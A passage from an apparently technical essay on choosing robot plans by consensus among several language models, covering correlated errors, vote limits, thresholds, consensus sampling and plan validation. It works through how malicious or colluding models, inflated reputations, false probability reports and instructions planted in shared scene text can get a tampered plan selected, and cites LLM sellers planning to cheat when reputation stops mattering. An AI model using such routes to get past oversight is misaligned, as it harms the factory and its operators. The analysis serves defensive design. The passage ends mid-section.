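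In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used the original specification and tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, whereas 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, found in programs written by different agents in different languages, was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

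Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting the worst programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times, close to the number for a typical faulty program on its own. A majority vote can correct a mistake that only one program makes, but when two of the three programs have the same fault, the group has it too.

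### How many votes a pool is worth

The effective number of votes summarises how much independent information a pool provides. For k models with an average pairwise error correlation of φ, it is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey research. A pollster learns less from ten interviews in one household than from ten in different households, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Every model counts in full when φ is 0, and the whole pool counts as one model when φ is 1. The total cannot exceed 1/φ, however many models the operator adds.

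| Average error correlation | 2 models | 4 models | 5 models | 9 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.54 | 2.11 | 2.27 | 2.65 | 3.33 |
| 0.39 | 1.44 | 1.84 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.47 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 1.74 | 1.89 | 2.13 |

The row for 0.39 matches a panel that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and the last four added only 0.22 of a vote.

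All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Methods that gave more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulated accuracy.

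Some of the errors may be reasonable interpretations, because people disagreed about many of the items. A factory would have the same problem if it marked every departure from one reference plan as a mistake.

### The limit on any selector

Effective votes are calculated from pairs of models, but on some requests every model in the pool is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a rule that returns one of the models' answers must fail on those requests, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, the share of requests on which all the models are wrong. This limit applies to every rule that picks one of the submitted plans, including row sums, Krum and learned aggregators, but not to rules that build a new plan.

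A selector can improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β. If the best model is wrong on 10% of requests and every model is wrong on the same 6%, a perfect selector would add four percentage points of accuracy.

Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β for pools of three or more models. A small example shows why. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 requests wrong, and each pair is wrong together on 3. The error correlation for every pair is 0.22. This can happen in at least two ways:

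| | Every pair fails on the same 3 requests | Each pair fails on a different 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 9 |
| Exactly one wrong | 21 | 12 |
| None wrong | 76 | 79 |

β is 3% in the first case and 0 in the second, yet a vote may do worse in the second. If two wrong models always return the same wrong plan, the vote selects a wrong plan on nine requests instead of three. β limits the accuracy a selector could achieve, but a consensus module's actual accuracy also depends on how often a wrong plan has more support than the correct one.

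Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition-style maths problems. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model got 83.6% right, and any selector could get at most 94.8% right. Any four of these models would fail together at least as often as all 67 did, because adding a model cannot increase the number of problems that every model gets wrong.

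A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations of all the pairs predicted a β of only 2.3%. A simpler version that used one average correlation was accurate for two models, but for all 67 the true rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every model gets wrong, to which pairwise correlations give too little weight.

The question format strongly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 (12.7%). When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one is likely to be right even by guessing. On 63 hard programming problems, where guessing does not help, all 18 models failed on five. These counts are small, but a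 plan is also an open-ended answer, so a factory should not rely on a low β measured on multiple-choice questions.

### When the vote does worse than its best member

A vote may not select the right answer even when some model in the pool has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%.

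The researchers blame correlated errors, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The large differences in accuracy also contributed, because the weakest model got only 57.7% right and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Weak models would have done little harm if their errors had been independent. Fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy of about 75% would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

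Whether two models came from the same company was a poor guide to whether they behaved alike. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and the strongest models formed a separate group.

Chen found the same problem in pools of three, where two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Across all 455 possible trios from a set of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

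Diversity did help when Chen compared models of similar accuracy. A mixed group had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best single model. With three answers each, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On maths problems the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

A pool of unequal models can beat its best member if the weights come from past results. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on prediction-market questions. Two aggregators trained on 160 older questions were more accurate on 94 newer ones than any single model or simple average. A plain weighted combination did about as well as a neural network. Unlike Keramat and colleagues' reputation score, which depends on how often the models had agreed, Douven's weights came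 from actual outcomes.

### Choosing the pool

The operator should consider accuracy first. A model that is clearly worse than the others is a poor addition even if its errors are unusual, unless the module has reliable weights to keep it from outvoting better models. Among models of similar accuracy, the best choices fail on different requests. A candidate that is right where the others share a mistake is especially valuable, but its plan will still lose if it is the only correct one. Counting how many of the module's final choices the new model would correct, and how many it would make wrong, is therefore more useful than counting how often it is right when the others are wrong.

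The prompt is another source of shared errors, because all four models get the same one. Rewording it for each model may not be enough to prevent them. In Ding's main experiment, 53 participants wrote their own prompts for OpenAI models. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, although usually only two or three did. Kohli's panel was also worth about the same number of votes under three different prompts, though all the judges got the same prompt each time.

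Changing the order of the material may do more. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across orders on only 56% of them, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. A factory could list the robots, skills and examples in a different order for each model, so that mistakes caused by position are less likely to coincide. But accuracy fell in Ding's test when the options moved, so the operator should check that the new prompts work as well as the old one.

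Choosing models from different vendors cannot fix errors caused by missing facts. Some of the hardest Colombian law questions referred to documents that the researchers had not given the models. Similarly, if nobody has told the models that paint covers the code, several may plan to paint first. The operator should give that fact to all the models, because if only one gets it, the others may outvote its correct plan.

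Another model may add little even if its vendor, prompt and information differ from those of the others. With an average error correlation of 0.39, going from four models to five adds about 0.11 effective votes, and going from five to nine adds 0.23. A fifth model is easier to justify if the factory also expects tampering, because three good plans remain even if one model is malicious and another is badly mistaken. Three good plans out of five are enough to limit how far the winner can be from the good plans.

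### Evidence on plans

Almost all of these measurements come from questions with fixed answers or from programs that researchers could test. None of the studies measured how often language models write the same wrong plan for a robot.

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of model. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict from an image where a sequence of robot actions will lead. They further trained three copies of an existing model, each with different random choices, and used all three to score the same candidate sequences. The planner then chose the sequence with the best average score, after a penalty for disagreement among the copies. On a simulated pushing task, this raised the success rate from 89.6% for a single copy to 92.0%. Using a single copy to score three times as many candidates gave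 89.3%.

In their analysis, averaging reduces the errors specific to one copy and leaves the errors that all the copies share, which fits the results on programs and questions. But their models score plans that a search program generated, whereas the factory's models each write their own plans.

The factory's wrong plans may match more or less often than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Matches could be rarer because a plan can go wrong in far more ways than the three that a question with three wrong options allows. But the models have no options to guess from, and a familiar routine could lead most of the pool to the same mistake, which would make matches more common.

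## Which kinds of tampering the module catches

The module measures only how far each plan is from the others. An attacker can control that distance, unlike a model that errs by accident. The module reliably rejects a tampered plan when one supplier cheats and the honest models all return the same plan. It protects less as the honest plans start to differ, and little once an attacker controls half the pool or the text that every model reads.

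### One altered plan against three identical ones

Suppose three honest models return the same plan, and the fourth plan has a similarity of s to it. Each honest plan scores 3 + s and the tampered plan scores 1 + 3s, so the honest plans lead by 2(1 − s). That lead is positive unless the fourth plan is identical to the rest. Before reputation comes in, the module therefore rejects any change that the plan format records, however small. (A changed destination is not recorded.)

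The more of a plan the attacker changes, the further the tampered plan scores below the honest ones. If the attacker keeps two steps of a five-step plan and replaces the other three with steps the honest plans lack, the honest plans score 3.40 and the tampered plan scores 2.20. If the attacker only adds a photograph, the scores are 3.83 and 3.50. With one photograph added to a 20-step plan, they are 3.95 and 3.86.

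Keramat and colleagues designed their module for roughly this case. A lead of 0.09 is enough if nothing else affects the result. But small differences among the honest plans, or among the reputation scores, can easily outweigh it.

### When the honest plans differ

Four models might each add one step to the five-step plan Grasp, ScanQR, Paint, Navigate, Deposit. The first adds a Navigate at the start, the second adds a measurement after the scan, and the third adds a second scan. The fourth, whose supplier is malicious, adds a Cut that ruins the painted part. Any two of these plans share only the five original steps, so every pair has a similarity of 5/6 and all four plans score 3.50. If the module breaks the tie at random, the robots ruin the part one time in four.

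Similarity measures how far a plan is from the group, and the Cut is no further away than the second scan. The matrix would be the same if the fourth model had added a harmless step instead.

The attacker can also win outright. Suppose each honest model gets a different step wrong, putting Measure in place of ScanQR, Cut in place of Paint, or Join in place of Navigate, and the attacker returns the correct plan with a photograph added. The honest plans have a similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.67 to the attacker's plan, which wins with a score of 3.00 to their 2.87. This result is awkward to judge because the tampered plan is also the only one that would get the part scanned, painted and delivered.

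Two designs for networks of language models address small changes to answers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of ten agents, three of them malicious. In some tests, a malicious agent changed a single arithmetic operation or a boundary value in an otherwise honest answer. MiniRep scores each answer partly by its agreement with the others and partly by a small language model's judgement of whether the content looks right. In one set-up with altered boundary values, it got 69% of maths problems right, compared with 54% for the best of seven other methods.

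It is less clear whether MiniRep resists tampering in particular or is simply better at choosing answers. Averaged over all the attacks on maths problems, it scored 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. Without any attack, the scores were 66.75% and 59.25%, so its lead was about the same. Checking content is still the right way to catch the Cut, which a competent checker should notice. The photograph is harder to catch, because a plan that includes it still does everything the user asked.

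Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, studied deviations small enough to escape notice. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo had to agree on a number between 0 and 1 by exchanging values with their neighbours, while malicious agents reported values slightly different from their real ones. With the defence, agents queried one another repeatedly with small random changes to the input, dropped the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. This cut the honest agents' average deviation from 0.125 to 0.013.

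The method removes errors that vary from one reply to the next. A model with a standing instruction to add a photograph would add it every time, so repeating the query would only make the step look more reliable. A request to paint a part also has no obvious equivalent of a small random change, though an operator could try rewording it.

### Two providers working together

In the earlier four-plan example, A and B returned the correct plan, C left out the scan and D added a photograph. If B's supplier is also malicious and returns the same plan as D, the matrix becomes:

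| | A | B | C | D | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (correct)** | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.47 |
| **B (tampered)** | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.50 |
| **C (omits the scan)** | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.13 |
| **D (tampered)** | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.50 |

The tampered plan wins because its two copies match exactly, while the two honest plans differ by one step. If the honest plans had matched too, all four scores would have tied.

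The attackers no longer need to stay close to the honest plans either. Two identical malicious plans that share no steps with A or C would still win, by 2.00 to 1.80. An honest majority limits how far the winner can be from the honest plans, but that limit disappears when half the pool is malicious.

Keramat and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the providers are malicious, which excludes this case, but the assumption fails if an attacker alters a model that two of the products share. MiniRep deals with this by capping the total influence of agents that share a model, but the operator has to know which agents share one. The cap does nothing against two separate suppliers that cooperate.

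A narrow honest majority may not be enough to stop a tampered answer from being chosen. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents write answers and others score them. It combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In a test on one question, malicious evaluators gave full marks to a tampered answer and zero to every other. With eight honest evaluators, the system chose an honest answer against six malicious ones but the tampered answer against seven.

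The eight honest evaluators were still a majority of the fifteen, but their scores varied widely, which gave the seven identical score sheets more influence. Two identical tampered plans gain influence in much the same way when the honest plans differ. The tampered answer was also easy to mark down, since Jo and Park had made it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers.

One design appears to work even when most agents are malicious. CP-WBFT, from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to confident agents. It first lets each agent adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activity, the group got every problem right even though six of its seven agents were "malicious".

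Those six agents ran on a weaker model and were not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers had picked ten problems per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly. The factory also couldn't use this version with commercial models whose internal activity it cannot read. It would have to use the version that asks the models how confident they are, which was right on only 30% of problems in a safety task with every agent connected to every other.

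Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when malicious agents lie about their confidence. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol each solved every problem in a competition maths set on their own. The researchers then added three malicious agents that always claimed full confidence. Under CP-WBFT, the honest agents' majority answer was right on 10% of the problems.

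In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent ignores what the others claim and scores their answers itself. It discards up to a fixed number of the answers it rates below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. With the same seven agents, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time. The method needs many model calls, with seven agents making 91 per question over six rounds.

The result depends on honest agents recognising bad answers. The honest agents could already solve the problems, and the malicious ones only repeated stored answers from a weaker model. Lee and colleagues tested no other attack, and they point out that an overconfident agent might discard correct answers. The factory's models could score one another's plans in the same way, but each would have to recognise an extra photograph as a reason for a low score.

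### A good record followed by one bad plan

The factory's module doesn't use self-reported confidence, but it multiplies each plan's consensus score by the reputation of the model that produced the plan. This weighting weakens the protection even in the favourable case, where three honest plans match exactly.

Suppose that, on every earlier request, the malicious supplier's model returned the correct five-step plan, while each of the other three models got a different step wrong. The malicious supplier's model then has a reputation of 3.4, and the others have 3.0. On the next request, the other three models all return the correct plan, and the malicious supplier's model returns the same plan with a photograph added. The correct plans have a higher consensus score than the tampered one, 3.83 against 3.50, but the tampered plan wins by 11.9 to 11.5 once the scores are multiplied by reputation.

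That history is extreme, but a much milder one is enough when the plan is longer. If the honest models had made such mistakes on only a quarter of the earlier requests, and all four models had agreed on the rest, the reputations would be 3.85 and 3.75. That difference is enough to get a photograph into a 20-step plan.

A reputation that averages all past scores also falls slowly. If a model with a reputation of 3.85 after 100 requests returned a plan that shared no steps with any other, its reputation would drop only to 3.82. The average weights every request equally, so a reputation earned by moving boxes correctly carries full weight when the request is to cut an expensive part.

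Language models may see this kind of opportunity without anyone pointing it out. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), models acted as sellers in a simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard. The researchers didn't tell them to cheat, but probed what they were planning. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when reputation would no longer matter. Of the sellers, 63% planned to start again under a new identity and 23% planned "value imbalance", which usually means behaving well in small deals and cheating in large ones.

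Those sellers had something to gain, so we can't infer from the rates how often a planning model would behave this way. But the factory has similar weak points. A supplier whose contract is about to end has little reason to protect its reputation, and one with a poor record could return under a new product name.

MiniRep is designed to fix this by letting evidence about the current answer override the agent's record. It tracks recent and long-term quality separately and keeps a history of suspicious behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested it on coding problems against agents that behaved well at first and attacked later. It beat the best alternative in five of eight set-ups, tied in two and lost in one. The wins were by one to three problems out of 100.

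*AgentReputation* (2026) proposes keeping separate reputations for different kinds of task, so that an agent's skill at debugging doesn't count as evidence that it can audit security. The factory could separate requests that move parts from requests that alter them. This would stop a supplier from using trust earned on one kind of request to exploit the other, although the supplier could still behave well on cheap cutting jobs and then tamper with an expensive one.

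It seems safer to take reputation out of the selection formula. The operator could use a model's record to decide whether it stays in the pool, and choose among the remaining models' plans by consensus score alone. Three matching honest plans would then always outscore a fourth that differed from them.

### When every model reads the same misleading text

All these cases assume that at least some of the models have not been tampered with. An attacker may not need to corrupt any supplier if it can influence something all the models read, such as the request, the standard prompt or a description of the scene. If a false note in the scene description leads all four models to include the same unwanted step, their plans match and each scores 4.00. Four matching correct plans would get the same scores, so the module cannot detect this kind of tampering.

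The same planted instructions tend to mislead models from different companies. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested models that carry out tasks on websites. When a planted instruction diverted GPT-5 from its task, it also diverted the other models 82.5% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 90% of the time. Instructions that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, also worked on the others only 39.1% of the time. Text that misleads the most robust model in a pool will therefore probably mislead most of the others.

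Suppose an instruction has misled one model in the factory, and each of the other three has an independent 82.5% chance of following it too. At least three of the four models would then be misled 92% of the time. If each had a 39.1% chance instead, this would happen 34% of the time. These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may resist such instructions better. But a larger pool doesn't help if each added model is more likely than not to follow the same instruction.

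The designs for networks of language models offer little protection against tampering with the question, because they don't check it. MiniRep's checker judges answers against the task information the agents received, so false information could mislead the checker too. Jo and Park assume that users are honest. In Lee and colleagues' design, agents judge one another's answers against the question they share.

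The factory's ledger stores a fingerprint of the user's request, so an auditor could detect a change made after the app logged the request. The fingerprint doesn't help if the misleading text was there from the start or reached the models another way, such as on a label that a camera read.

Giving the models information from separate sources might help more. If two models got their scene description from a camera and two from the inventory database, a false label in one source would reach only half the models. The plans would disagree, which would at least reveal a problem. But plans would also differ more often on ordinary requests, without any tampering.

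### Whoever controls the module

Whoever controls the module can pass on any plan, regardless of what the suppliers sent. In *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to central selection for this reason, and because the whole system stops if the selector fails. In their design, one model acts as leader and proposes its answer. The others compare it with their own answers, and it passes if the models voting for it hold more than two thirds of the total weight. Each model's weight depends on its answer quality and trustworthiness.

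This spreads out the power to choose but still requires trust. The leader also sets the other models' weights for the round, so a malicious leader could influence whether its own answer passes. In the simulations, Luo and colleagues drew the trust values from a probability distribution instead of learning them from behaviour. They also had four models propose how self-driving cars should respond to 20 road accidents. Fifteen volunteers gave the group's choices an average of 92.25 out of 100, while the individual models averaged between 86 and 88. This is evidence that the group gives better answers, but the test didn't include a malicious model.

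Jo and Park object to using any leader, because several malicious leaders in a row can delay a decision, and the group can accept a mediocre answer when better ones exist. In DecentLLMs, every evaluator receives all the scores and determines the winner itself, so the user can go with the answer most evaluators report. This took about 221 seconds per request in Jo and Park's tests, compared with about two seconds for the factory's models to return their plans.

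Having the models discuss the choice until they agree is less promising. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups with no malicious members reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of runs, even though they had no stake in which number they chose. Merely mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present cut the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Malicious agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely got a bad value accepted. In a factory, such agents would stop the work but would be unlikely to get a tampered plan sent to the robots.

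Comparing plans with LCS doesn't require any of this machinery. The formula always gives the same result, so anyone with the four plans can recompute the matrix and check the winner. Keramat and colleagues write in one place that only the final result goes on the ledger, and in another that the contract stores the models' responses. The difference matters for auditing because an auditor with only the winning plan cannot tell whether it should have won.

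The factory could also run the comparison inside the smart contract. Each organisation's computers would then calculate the winner separately, so no single operator could substitute another plan. This wouldn't work if a language model judged the similarity, since its answers could vary between computers. The suppliers would also have to sign their plans, because otherwise the intermediary that carries them to the ledger could change them.

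## When to refuse, and what to check besides agreement

Keramat and colleagues' rule selects a plan even when the four plans have no steps in common. Every plan then has a consensus score of 1, and the tie-break determines which plan the robots follow. A threshold would let the module refuse in such cases. But no threshold helps when all the models make the same mistake, so a factory also needs to check what a plan would do.

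### Setting a minimum score

The simplest threshold is a minimum consensus score. The table applies a minimum of 3.6 to examples from earlier sections.

| What the four models returned | Highest score | Plan selected | With a minimum of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct plans, one with a photograph added | 3.83 | Correct | Passes |
| Three plans that paint before scanning, one correct plan | 3.80 | Wrong | Passes |
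| Two correct plans, one without the scan, one with a photograph | 3.63 | Correct | Passes |
| Two identical tampered plans, one correct plan, one without the scan | 3.50 | Tampered | Refuses |
| Four plans that each add a different step, one of them a ruinous Cut | 3.50 | Any of the four | Refuses |
| One correct plan, three that each omit a different step | 3.40 | Correct | Refuses |
| Two separate jobs, with two models starting on each | 3.00 | Correct | Refuses |

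This minimum refuses the tampered plan and the Cut, but it also refuses two correct plans and accepts one that paints over the code. Raising or lowering it doesn't solve the problem, because the plan that paints too early scores higher than most of the correct ones.

A fixed minimum is also more lenient with long plans. If the four plans that each add a different step had 20 steps in common instead of five, they would score 3.86, and the module might send the Cut to the robots. An operator could instead require a certain number of matching plans, such as three out of four, after allowing for harmless reordering. A single added photograph would then count as disagreement in a plan of any length, but an unnecessary Navigate would too, so the module would refuse more often over trivial differences.

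### What a stricter threshold costs

The table uses Liu's formulas to estimate roughly what happens to 100 typical requests under each rule. It assumes the earlier pool of four models, each right 90% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3 and an even chance that a wrong model gives the shared wrong answer.

| Matching plans required | Correct plan passed on | Wrong plan passed on | Refused |
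|---|---|---|---|
| None (ties broken at random) | 95.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Two, and more than any rival | 94.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Three | 89.6 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| All four | 75.7 | 0.07 | 24.2 |

Requiring two matching plans stops about two wrong plans for every correct one it refuses. Raising the requirement from two to three refuses three more correct plans for each additional wrong one it stops, and raising it from three to four refuses about 21 more for each. Requiring four only makes sense if a wrong plan does far more damage than a delay.

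Requiring all four models to agree also lets one malicious supplier stop the factory by returning an odd plan every time. If only three must agree, the factory can still accept a plan when the other three models agree.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested thresholds on groups of identical copies of one model. They measured accuracy (the share of all questions that the group answered correctly), yield (the share that it answered) and trust (the share of its answers that were correct). They proved that raising the threshold cannot increase accuracy or yield, because the threshold affects only whether the group's answer is accepted, not what any copy answers.

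Raising the threshold usually improved trust. In one test, copies of Llama3-8B extracted facts from 500 reports by cardiac surgeons and anaesthesiologists. Trust rose from 70% to 93% for the severity of a leaking heart valve, from 85% to 94% for the severity of a narrowed one, and from 94% to 98% for a measure of how well the heart pumps. The researchers describe the loss of yield as relatively modest.

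In another test, 50 copies of Llama3-70B did arithmetic without showing their work. With a strict threshold, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 61% to 88% on multiplication, but only from 48% to 65% on expressions with several operations, so about a third of the accepted answers on those expressions were still wrong. Four models from different companies might do better.

On a misleading request, a stricter agreement threshold can make the plans that pass less likely to be correct. Suppose each of four models independently has a 60% chance of returning the same wrong plan and a 40% chance of returning the correct one. If the module requires three matching plans, 27% of the plans it passes on are correct. If it requires four, only 16% are, although the stricter threshold passes on far fewer wrong plans in total.

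When the module refuses, it should show a person the steps on which the plans differ. "One plan leaves out the scan and another adds a photograph" is much easier to act on than a score of 3.40. Rerunning the models until they agree is less safe, because each run is another chance for them to agree on a wrong plan.

### Consensus sampling

A similarity score gives a tampered plan credit for every step it copied. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that avoids this because it is based on how likely each model was to write exactly the same output.

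The method is designed for harms that nobody can detect by looking at the output. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture. But that model was much more likely than the others to produce that exact picture, and comparing the models' probabilities reveals this.

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time and assigns a probability to each, so multiplying these gives the probability of a whole plan. The operator chooses s, the number of models out of k that it assumes are safe, without having to know which ones. It also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt works like this:

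1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a plan.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models would have written that exact plan.
3. Average the s smallest probabilities, and divide the result by the average of all k.
4. Accept the plan with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise, try again.

After R failed attempts, the method abstains.

Suppose there are three models and two are honest, so k is 3 and s is 2. Each model can return the correct plan, a harmless variant or a plan with an unrequested photograph. The malicious model always returns the plan with the photograph.

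| | Correct plan | Harmless variant | Photograph added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Honest model 2 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Malicious model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the two smallest | 30% | 14.5% | 1% |
| Average of all three | 43.3% | 22.7% | 34% |
| Chance of acceptance | 69% | 64% | 3% |

Picking a model at random and using its plan would give the user a photograph 34% of the time. With up to five attempts, consensus sampling does so 2.1% of the time and abstains 4.8% of the time. With one attempt, it returns a photograph 1% of the time but abstains on more than half of requests.

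The method guarantees that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, this limit is 5 × 1% = 5%. The chance that an attempt produces a given plan and accepts it is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give that plan, because the average over all k models cancels out. This can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models give the plan. Summing over all unsafe plans and all R attempts gives the limit. The limit holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to list the unsafe plans in advance.

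How often the method abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The honest models in the example have a very high overlap of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues consider an overlap of 0.2 with the same k and s, where the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9 to the power of R. Getting that below 1% takes 44 attempts, and the limit on risk is then 44 times the safe models' own risk. They prove that no other method can reduce both abstention and worst-case risk.

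They describe low overlap as a crucial limitation. Even well-behaved language models may overlap very little, since small differences in style make it unlikely that two models would write the same long text word for word. Short outputs in a fixed format should overlap more, so the method suits robot-and-skill plans better than essays. They also note that the method needs several safe models, that the risk can build up over repeated requests, and that text which misleads every model will defeat it.

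The method also assumes that each model's stated probabilities are true, but a malicious supplier could lie to the factory about them. Suppose the malicious model in the example always writes the photograph but reports a probability of only 1% for it. All three probabilities are then 1%, so the ratio is 1 and the method accepts the photograph whenever it picks that model. For the guarantee to hold, someone other than the suppliers would have to run the models or verify the probabilities.

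### Answering instead of refusing

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that consensus sampling abstains too often. They also argue that malicious models can make an unsafe output relatively more likely to pass by giving safe outputs very low probabilities.

Reliable Consensus Sampling is a version of consensus sampling that never abstains. It keeps the rejected outputs, and if all R attempts fail, it shortlists the s that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest sum.

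The 2025 preprint of *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports tests on probability distributions that the researchers built from the outputs of three Qwen models. Altered versions stood in for the unsafe models. The researchers counted an output as safe if a safe model produced it, whatever it contained. The table gives the percentage of requests with each result, and the unsafe shares were calculated by subtraction.

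| | Original: safe | Original: unsafe | Original: no answer | Revised: safe | Revised: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

The revised method gives far more safe answers, and a larger share of its answers are safe. But it gives about twice as many unsafe answers, because it answers requests that the original refuses.

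The three-model example shows how this can happen. When k − s is 1, the revised method returns the shortlisted plan with the highest probability from any single model. The malicious model gave its own plan 100%, so the method returns that plan whenever it is shortlisted, which happens in about 35% of the cases where the original method would abstain. The user's overall chance of getting a photograph rises from 2.1% to 3.8%.

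The revision makes sense for a chatbot, which would be useless if it refused 72% of requests. An answer is less necessary in a factory, where a person can take over a refused request but can't undo a paint job. If the module refused that often, the operator would do better to fix the prompt or the plan format than to force the module to choose.

### Checking whether the plan works

To catch a mistake that every model makes, a program needs information that the models didn't use or got wrong.

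A plan validator uses a description of what each action requires and changes. VAL, by Howey, Long and Fox, is a well-known example for plans written in a standard planning language. The validator starts from the current state of the factory and checks the plan one step at a time. Suppose that, in the description, ScanQR requires a visible code and Paint covers the code. If a plan puts Paint before ScanQR, the validator stops at ScanQR and rejects the plan, even if every model wrote the same one.

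The validator also checks whether the plan reaches its goal. If the part must end up scanned, painted and delivered, a plan without the scan fails. But someone has to turn the user's English request into that goal, and a language model doing this may misread the request the same way the planners did. The app could avoid this by showing the user the goal and asking for confirmation before any model starts planning.

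A plan with an unrequested photograph passes both tests, and would also pass a comparison of final states. The module could remove each step in turn and run the validator again. If the plan still reaches its goal without the photograph, the module can flag that step as unnecessary. This would also flag harmless steps such as an extra Navigate, so a flag should probably lead to a closer look instead of an automatic refusal.

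A validator catches only what its description covers. If the engineers forgot to write that paint covers the code, it will accept a plan that paints first. A physical simulation can find other problems, such as two arms colliding or a part being out of reach, but it only shows whether the robots can carry out the plan. For example, in *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) inserted harmful behaviour into household plans, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on, and ran the plans in the VirtualHome simulator to confirm that they worked. When an action failed because an earlier step was missing, such as walking to the kitchen, they added that step.

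### Fixed safety rules

Safety rules can forbid a plan that is possible and does what the user asked. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that starts from general rules such as "respect privacy" and "do not physically harm anyone".

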